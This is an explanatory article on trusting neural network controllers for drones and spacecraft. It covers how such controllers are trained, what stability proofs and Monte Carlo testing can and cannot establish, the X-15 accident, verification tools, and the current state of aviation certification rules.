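# Trust in neural network flight controllers: what control theory can guarantee and where the guarantees stop

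## How a neural network controls a vehicle

A neurocontrolled system is a physical system, such as an aircraft, a drone or a spacecraft, whose control commands come from a trained neural network. Throughout the flight, the network repeatedly receives an estimate of the vehicle's motion and returns a command to the motors or thrusters. Engineers studied such systems in the 1990s, and better training methods and faster computers have since made them workable on realistic vehicles. Much of the work on spacecraft comes from the Advanced Concepts Team of the European Space Agency (ESA). *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018), written by three of the team's members, describes the main obstacle to using such controllers, which is that a trained network's formula gives little insight into how the vehicle will behave. Industries that must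 validate a controller therefore tend to choose another kind, even where a network would perform as well, though control theory can supply part of the proof they need.

### State, command and feedback

The state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes a vehicle's motion at a given moment. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025), in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, use seven numbers for a spacecraft that has to save fuel: three for position, three for velocity and one for mass. The command, written u, is whatever the controller can choose, here the direction of the thrust and a throttle setting between 0 and 1. Physics then gives the rate at which the state changes:

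dx/dt = f(x, u)

A spacecraft that fires its engine on a fixed timetable flies in open loop, because nothing that happens to it changes the timetable. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site of a Caltech control textbook, defines feedback as a connection between dynamical systems in which each influences the other, and a closed loop as a set of systems connected in a cycle. A vehicle controlled by a neural network flies in closed loop, because the network computes each command from the vehicle's state, and the command changes the state that determines the next command.

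Feedback can hold a vehicle on course even when its mass or engine differs from the design. It can also destabilise the vehicle, and it lets sensor noise affect the motion. With feedback, a small error on the training data is rather weak evidence that a network will fly the vehicle well, because each slightly wrong command moves the vehicle to a state slightly outside the data, where the next command may be worse.

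### Planning, tracking, and a network that does both

In most control systems, one component computes a trajectory x_d(t) that the vehicle can fly, and a tracking controller measures the error e = x − x_d and drives it towards zero. *Software Enabled Control* calls this two-degree-of-freedom design. It is useful because, while the error stays small, the designer can approximate the error's behaviour with linear equations and stabilise those.

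Space missions work this way too. Specialists on the ground compute the trajectory long before launch and upload it, and the on-board controller corrects deviations from it. *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2023) notes that this method has a good record but is sub-optimal. After a missed engine burn, the best route to the target may not return to the original trajectory, but a tracking controller steers back to it regardless. Model predictive control avoids this problem by solving the optimisation again on board from the current state and applying only the first part of the solution. Few missions use it, because spacecraft computers are limited and numerical solvers are not reliable enough.

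On a drone, a stack of controllers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate usually does the tracking, and engineers tune these controllers to the drone's mass, inertia and motors. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) replaces this stack with a single pretrained network called RAPTOR. A separate planner still supplies the path that RAPTOR follows.

A guidance and control network, or G&CNET, removes the division. It is a small feedforward network N that maps the vehicle's state directly to a near-optimal command, u = N(x), without any reference trajectory. Putting it into the equation of motion gives the closed loop:

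dx/dt = f(x, N(x))

On a quadcopter, a G&CNET sends its commands straight to the motors. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), the networks on most racing drones instead output a total thrust and a set of rotation rates, which an inner-loop controller converts into motor commands. A network that commands the motors directly has beaten champion human pilots in a race.

Inside the network the arithmetic is simple. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every resulting number through a fixed curve σ, the activation function:

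next layer = σ(W · current layer + b)

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. The G&CNETs of Holt and colleagues have three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with 2,435 parameters for minimum-time tasks and 2,500 for minimum-fuel tasks. At four bytes each, the parameters take up about 10 kilobytes. RAPTOR has 2,084 parameters. The network in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) is larger, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and roughly 34,000 parameters. So is the racing policy in *MonoRace* (2026), which maps 24 inputs to four motor commands through layers of 64 neurons. Language models have billions of parameters, and analysis methods that work on a few thousand may be hopeless at that scale.

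As Izzo and colleagues noted in 2018, the usual proof for a tracking controller does not apply once the reference trajectory is removed. That proof shows that deviations from the planned path die out. When a gust or a misfire pushes a vehicle aside, a G&CNET steers it along a new route to the target rather than back to the old one. The analyst therefore has to study whether the vehicle reaches the target, or how widely its routes spread.

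### The best command for every state

A G&CNET approximates a function that optimal control theory defines exactly. Suppose that a mission accumulates a cost at the rate ℓ(x, u), for instance the rate of propellant use, until the vehicle reaches its target. The value function v(x) is the lowest total cost at which the vehicle can reach the target from state x. Wherever v is differentiable, the best command is

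u_opt(x) = the u that minimises ℓ(x, u) + f(x, u) · ∇v(x)

The term ℓ is the cost the vehicle incurs now, and f · ∇v is the rate at which the remaining cost changes as the vehicle moves. The formula balances the present cost against reducing the remaining cost. This function is the optimal state-feedback. It depends only on the current state, so a feedforward network, which has no memory, can in principle represent it.

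The optimal command is hard to compute for every state. Even in simple systems it can jump, as when a thruster switches from full power to off, and the boundaries where it jumps have intricate shapes in the space of states. A solver can find the best trajectory from one starting state, but this takes considerable computation. Training a network amounts to doing many such computations on the ground so that the vehicle only needs to evaluate the network in flight, which is quick.

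### Learning from a solver or from a reward

Behavioural cloning trains the network by regression. A solver computes optimal trajectories, the engineer samples states from them along with the best command for each, and training adjusts the network until its output matches those commands. *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (2026) credits Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo with introducing this approach to real-time low-thrust guidance.

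A shortage of training examples was long a bottleneck. In *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks*, Izzo and Öztürk (2020) addressed it with a method they call backward generation of optimal examples. Pontryagin's theory of optimal control pairs the state with auxiliary variables called co-states, which equal the gradient of the value function. The method solves one transfer, slightly changes the co-states at arrival, and integrates the equations backwards in time. Each run produces an optimal trajectory from a new starting point and requires one integration instead of a search. Izzo and Öztürk generated 4,000,000 Earth–Venus transfers, whereas earlier datasets held at most about 12,000. In simulation, a spacecraft controlled by the resulting network used about 2% more propellant than the mathematical optimum.

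The training data are inconsistent at the target state. Every trajectory in the database ends there, but trajectories from different directions arrive with different commands, so a network trained on them outputs a command near the average. For a vehicle that should hover at the target, Izzo and colleagues replaced these entries with the one command that holds it still.

Reinforcement learning needs no solver. The network flies a simulated vehicle, a formula scores the result, and the algorithm changes the network's weights to raise the expected score. Holt and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the controller. During training, the simulator applies a random command centred on the network's output, so that the algorithm can compare alternatives. During evaluation, it applies the output itself.

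Much of the difficulty lies in the reward. Simply penalising the final errors in position and velocity worked badly, because during training the controller often matched the target's velocity while the spacecraft was still far from the target. The replacement reward relaxes the velocity requirement in proportion to the distance, so that the controller learns to close the distance first. It counts flight time only after both errors fall within tolerance. Such reward engineering is common, and Izzo and colleagues note in their 2023 review that it often leaves unclear what principle of optimality the finished controller obeys.

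Holt and colleagues trained networks by cloning and by reinforcement learning on four simulated tasks: a minimum-time transfer of about 4.5 years to a circular orbit around the Sun, a minimum-fuel flight from Earth to Mars, and minimum-fuel landings on the asteroid Psyche and the comet 67P. Without disturbances, cloning came closer to the optimum where its examples were good. On the long transfer, the cloned network took 5.0 days longer than the optimum and the reinforcement-learned one took 14.8 days longer. At Psyche, the cloned network used 0.74 kg more propellant than the optimum and the reinforcement-learned one used 5.03 kg more. The paper reports the 5.03 kg as 1.48% of arrival mass, but it is more than a third of the roughly 14 kg that the optimal manoeuvre burns.

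Disturbances reversed the ranking on most tasks. The table gives the percentage of 200 simulated runs that met the tolerances for both position and velocity at the target.

| Task | Training | Wrong initial state | Held commands and missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit | Cloning | 100 | 98.5 | 98 | 84.5 |
| Circular orbit | Reinforcement | 100 | 93 | 100 | 98.5 |
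| Earth–Mars | Cloning | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Earth–Mars | Reinforcement | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 87 |
| Psyche | Cloning | 22 | 64.5 | 82 | 0 |
| Psyche | Reinforcement | 100 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Comet 67P | Cloning | 100 | 19 | 0 | 100 |
| Comet 67P | Reinforcement | 100 | 96 | 74.5 | 100 |

Some of these numbers should be treated with caution. Even without disturbances, the cloned Earth–Mars network reached Mars at a relative speed of about 1,500 m/s, above the tolerance of 1,000 m/s. Its training examples all placed Mars at its position on one arrival date, so they didn't show how to steer a spacecraft that was early or late. This failure is due more to the dataset than to cloning. The comet results are also hard to reconcile. The cloned network missed by 102 m in the undisturbed case, where the tolerance was 5 m, but the paper counts every run with a wrong initial state as a success.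 The training conditions also differed, because reinforcement learning used random starts and random commands, while the cloned networks trained only on clean optimal trajectories.

It is still plausible that cloning is generally less reliable outside its examples and inherits the faults of its solver, while reinforcement learning generally loses some optimality and takes longer to train. On the comet landing, the solver found only a local optimum, a path of one and a half revolutions that took 15.7 hours. Reinforcement learning found a path of half a revolution that took 11.6 hours and used slightly less propellant. Training takes up to 24 hours with reinforcement learning, compared with one to three for cloning. Reinforcement learning has been more successful in drone racing, where air and motors are hard to model and the simulator can reward progress continuously. It is not yet clear which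 method is better for spacecraft, which fly in a well-understood environment with little propellant to spare.

Neither a small regression error nor a high reward proves that the closed loop is stable, though some training methods build in a guarantee.

### What stability means

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there, such as hover for a drone. At an equilibrium x_e nothing changes:

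f(x_e, N(x_e)) = 0

An equilibrium may be useless in practice, as a pencil balanced on its point shows. Asymptotic stability adds what is missing: states that start close enough stay close, and they converge to the equilibrium. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that

‖x(0) − x_e‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x_e‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0, and x(t) → x_e as t → ∞

Convergence alone is not enough, because a vehicle may stray far from its target state before returning to it. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a controller that swings a pendulum upright by pumping energy into it. The pendulum always returns to upright, but after a slight push it may first swing all the way round. A drone that took a similar detour before returning to hover could hit a wall.

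The definition does not specify how large δ is, and a proof of asymptotic stability may hold only for tiny deviations. The region of attraction measures the useful extent. It is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium:

R = { x(0) : x(t) → x_e as t → ∞ }

Tedrake shows that a heavily damped pendulum without a motor settles into the hanging position from any starting angle strictly between −π and π. These angles form the hanging position's region of attraction. When the region of attraction covers every possible state, Caltech's *Dynamic Behavior* calls the equilibrium globally asymptotically stable.

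A disturbance is an influence on the motion that the controller does not command, such as wind, sloshing fuel or an engine that fails to fire. The simplest description adds an unknown term w to the equation of motion and assumes a limit on its size:

dx/dt = f(x, N(x)) + w(t), with ‖w(t)‖ ≤ w_max

A drone in a steady wind may never settle exactly at its target, so it is reasonable to require only that bounded disturbances cause bounded errors. Sensor errors, unlike wind, enter through the network's input, so the network computes its command from a state slightly different from the true one.

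### A controller with one neuron

A real G&CNET is too large to analyse by hand, but a system with a single number as its state is not. Let x be a deviation from the target, for instance a small tilt, and let it obey

dx/dt = x + u

Without control this system is unstable. A deviation grows as x(t) = x(0)eᵗ, so that 0.01 becomes 1 in about 4.6 units of time. Now add the controller

u = −2 tanh(x)

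This is a neural network with one neuron. Its input weight is 1, its bias is 0, its activation function is the S-shaped curve tanh, and its output weight is −2. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the command never exceeds 2 in size. At x = 0.5 it is about −0.92, at x = 3 about −1.99, and beyond that it hardly changes however large the deviation becomes. The closed loop is

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x)

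and x = 0 is an equilibrium, because the deviation and the command are both zero there.

The limit of 2 represents the maximum thrust or torque that every vehicle has. Tedrake shows why such limits matter with a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it against gravity at every angle. From some states, the pendulum cannot go directly to the upright position and has to swing back and forth to gain energy. The networks that Izzo and colleagues analysed in 2018 also end in tanh functions, so their commands level off in the same way.

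## Why formal analysis is asked for before flight

Anyone can simulate the one-neuron controller from many different starting deviations and see which ones die out. Engineers usually check much larger networks the same way, by simulating many randomly drawn cases and counting the failures. This is called Monte Carlo testing. The first version of the ESA team's paper, *On the stability analysis of optimal state feedbacks* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018), makes the plainest case for doing more than this.

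### The argument of 2018

The argument for formal analysis starts with how little an engineer can tell about the closed loop from a network's formula. A conventional controller often has only a few gains, the factors by which it multiplies each measured error. An engineer can calculate how changing one gain affects the stability margin, which is how far the vehicle or its timing can depart from the design before the loop becomes unstable. Izzo and colleagues note that such margins are difficult to compute for a network and difficult to trace back to its training or architecture.

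Tracing them back matters because engineers retrain networks, and a small error on the training data does not determine the stability margin. Eight of the paper's quadcopter networks had almost the same average error, between 0.0059 and 0.0060, yet the longest delay they could tolerate ranged from 0.024 to 0.071 seconds. These networks differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining one network. It still makes it plausible that a retrained network would match the old one on the data but behave differently near hover. The evidence gathered for the old network would then not apply to the new one.

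According to Izzo and colleagues, most people who build these controllers analyse them only by Monte Carlo testing and "renounce to any formal guarantee". They cite no survey for this, but Holt and colleagues' later comparison of cloning and reinforcement learning fits the description, as it rests on 200 simulated runs for each kind of disturbance. Izzo and colleagues think this practice leads to a natural scepticism about neural controllers, especially in fields such as the space industry, where engineers must prove that a design meets its requirements.

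They set out to "narrow the gap between deep learning research and control theory". They calculated stability near hover, tolerance to delay and behaviour around a planned manoeuvre. They argued that such guarantees let people put more trust in a component that many regard as a dangerous black box.

Monte Carlo testing is itself a form of validation, so a neural network controller without a formal guarantee may still have a good deal of evidence behind it. Whether scepticism about such a controller is justified depends on how much a long series of simulations without failures can establish.

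### What clean simulations establish

Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction p of all cases. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The same formula applies to the 100% entries that Holt and colleagues reported. With 200 runs and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

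This bound holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. In the one-neuron example, the deviation x grows whenever x is larger than 2 tanh(x), which happens beyond about 1.915, and smaller deviations die out. Suppose a tester draws the starting deviations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About 1 draw in 7,800 lies beyond the limit in either direction, so there is a 28% chance that 10,000 runs show no failures. The tester would then correctly report that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. But if the deviations in flight have a standard deviation of 1, about 1 in 18 lies beyond the limit, which is nearly 200 times the reported bound. More runs with the original distribution would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate for that distribution more precise.

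Civil aviation indicates how rare failures should be when lives are at stake. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is guidance for manufacturers of large aeroplanes on how to show that their systems are safe. The guidance defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Such a condition should have an average probability on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, so that nobody expects it to occur during the service life of all aeroplanes of that type.

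The figure of one in a billion per flight hour is partly a convention. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the objective became fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was then assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each condition.

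By the formula above, a bound of one failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours. Ten thousand simulations of a two-second drone manoeuvre amount to less than six hours of flight, so on their own they cannot rule out a failure about every two hours.

Hours are much easier to accumulate in simulation than in flight. If a simple model runs 1,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 processors can simulate 3 billion hours in about four months, so the number of runs is sometimes manageable. Getting a reliable result is harder, because it is only as good as the simulator and the probabilities that engineers put into it. To claim one failure in a billion hours, they must know how often very rare gusts, sensor faults and combinations of the two occur, and they will seldom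 have the data for that.

The figure applies to large aeroplanes, and many drones and spacecraft can accept more risk. Even for large aeroplanes, it should not be treated as a pass mark for neural networks. The FAA intends its numerical values to supplement engineering judgement, and it regards a purely quantitative analysis as generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. A badly trained network is also a design error rather than a part that wears out at random. Still, the comparison shows that ordinary Monte Carlo testing can fall several orders of magnitude short of what the most demanding uses require.

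### The loss of the third X-15

Engineers have wrongly trusted a controller with a good flight record before. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. The third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which changed its own gains in flight to suit the air pressure. That aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe this as the first and only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The parallel with neural network controllers is loose, because the MH-96 was not a neural network and a trained network normally keeps its weights fixed in flight.

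*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline that matters for judging what part the controller played. One minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, when it was at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wing tip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights, and the aircraft slowly yawed to the right while ground control assured him that he was on course. Nearly four minutes after release, he reported a spin.

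The aircraft came out of the spin after three revolutions and entered an inverted dive. Then, 36 seconds after Adams first reported the spin, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The controller drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues say that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they class the controller's behaviour as only a contributing factor. The causal factors they list are that managers did not require environmental tests of the experiment, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to the malfunctions. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission once the signs of trouble were clear. He was also supposed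 to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation.

The original accident board placed more weight on the pilot. According to a history published by NASA, the board concluded that Adams let the aircraft deviate because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo. The history still attributes the final break-up to the MH-96. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, instead trace the loss of control to electrical, flight control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. On either account, the adaptive controller did not start the emergency, but it probably removed the remaining chance of surviving it.

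According to a NASA (2015) article on the later review, engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate in a limit cycle at or near its maximum gain, and they considered this harmless when they looked at the control system alone. The review explained the oscillation with describing function analysis, a classical technique for predicting when a nonlinear control system will oscillate. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, said, "If today's designers relied only on simulation, they may not have found this case."

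Orr's remark is an expert's judgement that nobody can test by rerunning the programme. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the MH-96's anomalous behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed a provably correct adaptive controller. But they knew which conditions to simulate because they were working after the accident. Analysis can help designers find such conditions before flight, even when it is not a proof. Describing function analysis, for example, is an approximation.

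The flight record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The third X-15 had returned from 64 earlier flights. Even if those flights had all been alike, the formula above would give an upper bound of about 4.6% on the chance of losing the aircraft on the next one. But the flights varied. The wing-tip experiment had flown on an X-15 before without incident, but only at lower altitudes, and NASA notes that the experiment's designers assumed it was acceptable everywhere. The arcing began in the thinner air higher up. A stability analysis of the controller would probably have missed this too, because the analysts would have had no reason to include an arcing motor. Only hardware tests under the right conditions could have revealed it.

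### Objections to requiring proof

Conventional controllers do not have a complete proof of safety either. The FAA lets manufacturers show that equipment functions properly by test, by analysis or by comparison with service experience on other aeroplanes. NASA took a similar approach to the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA, the designers chose a simple algorithm directly related to classical stability margins, and in 2013 they tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter, which flew more than 100 trajectories resembling the rocket's. It would be a double standard to accept stability margins and tests for such a controller but require a formal proof for a neural network.

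This objection seems right about the demand for complete proof, but it doesn't count against the demand for stability margins. A stability margin is itself the result of formal analysis, usually of a simplified linear model, and engineers have no such margin for a network that has only passed simulations. When Izzo and colleagues calculate how much delay a network tolerates, they supply something that engineers would normally expect of a conventional controller.

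A proof also applies only to a model, and a real vehicle has parts and faults that no model includes. The quadcopter in the 2018 paper moves only in a vertical plane, and its pitch rate follows the command instantly. A theorem about those equations cannot rule out a cracked propeller. Simulation has the same weakness, though usually to a lesser degree, because it can include sensor noise, flexible structures and software timing that would make a proof very hard. However, formal analysis can cover every state in a region of its model, while simulation leaves gaps between the states it samples. A sensible approach is to use a simple model for the proof and a detailed one for the simulations, then fly the vehicle to look for whatever both left out.

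Learned controllers have also flown well without any proof, including in drone races. Real flights are valuable evidence because they test the controller with the actual air, motors and timing. The same arithmetic applies to them as to simulations, so 1,000 flights without a crash put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability of a crash per flight, and only for similar flights. This may be more than enough for a racing drone, but a team sending a single probe to an asteroid cannot build up such a record before the mission.

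Better statistical methods can estimate the failure rate with far fewer runs than plain sampling. Importance sampling, for example, draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the original probability density and q(x) the altered one, a failure at x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. In the one-neuron example, the tester could draw the starting deviations with a standard deviation of 1 and still estimate the failure rate for a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten thousand runs would then produce about 555 failures instead of one or two, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate would fall from 88% of that rate to about 6%. Plain sampling would need some 2 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

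Methods of this kind greatly weaken any argument based on the number of runs needed. But their estimates still depend on p(x), so a tester who is wrong about how large the deviations are in flight will get a precise estimate for the wrong distribution. The tester also needs some idea of where the failures are. In the example, large deviations are obviously the dangerous ones, but a network with thousands of parameters may fail in a small and unexpected part of the state space. If the altered distribution rarely produces samples there, the estimate can look precise and be much too low.

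Refusing to fly a controller until someone has proved it safe could also lose missions. NASA cites a review of launch vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002, which found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated more than 40% of the failures that resulted from other malfunctions. That figure is not specific to neural networks, and it depends heavily on a judgment about what might have happened. But a network that can plan a new route after a missed engine burn could save a mission that a well-understood tracking controller would lose.

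For these reasons, it is hard to defend requiring a proof before a neural controller flies. A more modest argument for proofs is still defensible, and it is close to the claim in the 2018 paper about its own methods. A valid proof covers every state in a stated region, regardless of how likely each state is, including states that no tester would think to sample. No number of simulations drawn from a chosen distribution can provide this. However, the proof relies on a model that the engineers have to justify by other means.

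The value of formal analysis depends on what testing can achieve for the vehicle. For a small drone over an empty field, a few hundred flights may be enough to decide whether to trust the controller, because a crash costs little and engineers can repair the drone and try again. Engineers cannot learn from failures this way with a spacecraft that flies once or an aeroplane full of passengers, so it would be unwise to skip formal analysis when the methods can handle the network.

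## Turning a flight requirement into something that can be proved

Before proving anything, the analyst has to state which region and which model the proof will cover. Flight requirements rarely specify either. For example, "The aircraft shall stay under control in gusts" doesn't define control, the strength of the gusts, or how far the aircraft may tilt.

The analyst therefore has to settle the equations of the vehicle, the range of states in which it will operate, the size of every uncertainty, and the property to prove. In the one-neuron example, x can be a tilt, and a gust w(t) adds to its rate of change:

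dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) + w(t)

Suppose that the tilt never starts above 1.5 in either direction, that gusts never exceed 0.2, and that the aircraft counts as under control while its tilt stays within 1.5. The requirement becomes

if |x(0)| ≤ 1.5 and |w(t)| ≤ 0.2 for all t ≥ 0, then |x(t)| ≤ 1.5 for all t ≥ 0

This has a short proof. At a tilt of 1.5, the closed loop without wind changes the tilt at a rate of 1.5 − 2 tanh(1.5) ≈ −0.31. The strongest gust adds only 0.2, so the tilt shrinks there and cannot grow past 1.5. The same argument holds at −1.5. If gusts can reach 0.4, the claim is false, because a steady gust of that strength tips the aircraft over from a tilt of 1.5.

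### Matching the question to a tool

The choice of tool comes last, because each tool proves a different kind of property.

| Question | Mathematical property | Suitable tool | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vehicle return to hover after a small push? | Asymptotic stability of the equilibrium | Linear approximation of the closed loop at the equilibrium | The push is small and the closed loop is smooth there |
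| How late can a command arrive? | Delay margin | Linear approximation with a delay added | The delay is constant and the deviation small |
| Where does a manoeuvre end, for instance 1 km above an asteroid, if it starts slightly off plan? | Spread of states on the event manifold, the set of states at which the phase ends | Taylor map, a polynomial that gives the later state from small initial errors | The errors are small enough for the polynomial to be accurate |
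| From which states does the vehicle converge? | Region of attraction | Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that falls along every trajectory | The model is exact, or the proof allows for its errors |
| Can the vehicle enter a forbidden state? | The reachable set, which holds every state the closed loop can enter, contains no forbidden state | Reachability analysis, which computes a set that encloses the reachable set | Starting states and disturbances stay within their stated limits |
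| Does the result survive a wrong mass or a weak motor? | The property holds for every model in a stated family | Robust control methods, such as integral quadratic constraints | The real vehicle belongs to the family |
| How often does the vehicle fail in expected conditions? | Failure probability | Monte Carlo testing | The test cases follow the same distribution as the flights |

It is easy to mistake a proof of stability for a proof that the controller can recover from any tilt. The one-neuron controller is asymptotically stable at zero, so it recovers from small enough tilts, but it loses control when it starts from a tilt of 2.

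### A rocket landing, simplified until it could be proved

The AI4GNC Consortium's *Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation, and verification* (2022), the summary of a study for ESA, illustrates how much a real problem may have to shrink before the tools work. The consortium trained a network by reinforcement learning to land the first stage of a reusable rocket. The simulated rocket's state consisted of 14 numbers, covering mass, position, velocity, attitude and rotation. The network always succeeded without wind, but it failed in 30 of 1,000 runs with wind, which was absent from its training, mainly because the rocket touched down with slightly too much horizontal speed.

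For the formal analysis, the consortium used another network, trained only for vertical descent. The method used integral quadratic constraints, which describe a component by inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. The operating range was an altitude of 80 to 100 metres and a downward speed of 10 to 20 metres per second. The analysis guaranteed that every descent starting in this range passes through an altitude of 22 metres at 8 to 8.3 metres per second.

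This is a precise claim about the vertical model, but it could not have revealed the failures in the wind, because a vertical model has no horizontal speed. A claim about touchdown would also need an argument covering the last 22 metres.

The consortium also tried reachability analysis, but its tool could not handle the tanh function in the network's last layer. The engineers trained a small network to imitate tanh using simpler activation functions, and then trained a smaller network to imitate the whole controller. The reachable sets they computed therefore apply only to the imitation. To extend the result to the original controller, the proof would have to bound the difference between the two networks' commands over the whole operating range and include that bound as a disturbance. The consortium rated the potential of the constraint method as low for now and that of reachability analysis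 as medium, since both had worked only in one dimension.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits poorly

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept. They write requirements for what the software must do, break these into smaller requirements, link each one to the code that implements it, and test each one. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, because untested code may do something that no requirement calls for.

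Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this breaks down for a trained network. Nobody can link a weight to a requirement, because the weights have no human-readable meaning. Coverage also loses its value, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. For the one-neuron controller, a test at x = 0.5 runs the entire program but doesn't show what happens at x = 3, where the command has levelled off.

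Some of the ordinary process still applies. Engineers can trace and test the code that multiplies the matrices like any other software, and only the numbers inside the matrices are hard to trace. A requirement can still apply to the network as a whole or, better, to the closed loop. Proving that requirement partly replaces tracing, because the proof connects the requirement to the finished product. But the proof covers only the property the analyst thought to state, so it cannot replace the search for unwanted functions.

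The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must document their data, test the model on independent data, put numerical bounds on how well its performance carries over to new inputs, and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.

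The FAA has put more weight on the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the expected error, the output's sensitivity to changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This emphasis seems better suited to flight controllers. The quadcopter networks of 2018 that matched their training data equally well differed threefold in the delay they tolerated, and documentation of their training would not have shown this difference.

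Even so, most of these characteristics describe the network on its own, which can mislead. If u = −0.5 tanh(x) replaced the one-neuron controller, the vehicle would diverge from every tilt except exactly zero, because the command would always be weaker than the instability it has to overcome. Yet the new controller would look more robust on its own, because its output is four times less sensitive to sensor errors. An applicant with a learned flight controller should therefore add requirements on the closed loop, whether or not the guidance asks for them.

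### What the aviation rules currently allow

No generally binding rule yet sets out how to certify a neural network for an aircraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, EASA has yet to respond to them, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which can make it binding on a particular applicant.

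The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a strategy without detailed rules. The agency settles new questions project by project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement reached this way for a Collins neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a common standard that the two regulators could eventually accept, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. By then the committee had received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a publication date of 31 December 2026. Publication would not make the standard binding, but applicants could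 rely on it if the regulators recognised it.

The obstacle to using a neural network for flight control is the assurance level, since none of this guidance excludes control functions by name. Aviation engineers grade components by the worst effect of an error, from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety). EASA will initially accept no machine learning at level A or B, and the draft standard goes no higher than level C. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, less critical uses, and the altitude adviser is at level D. A network with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces would normally be at level A, which rules it out for now, but a controller whose failure does less harm might qualify. The draft standard covers uncrewed aircraft, and the FAA regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as good places to gain experience.

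EASA also classifies systems by how much people supervise them. Its existing guidance covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. A guidance and control network flying a drone unsupervised would count as "advanced automation", which is covered in a new issue of the guidance proposed in June 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, concludes that autonomous flight control has great potential but that certification methods must advance significantly first. It also assesses on-board monitoring, or runtime assurance, as a way to limit the risk.

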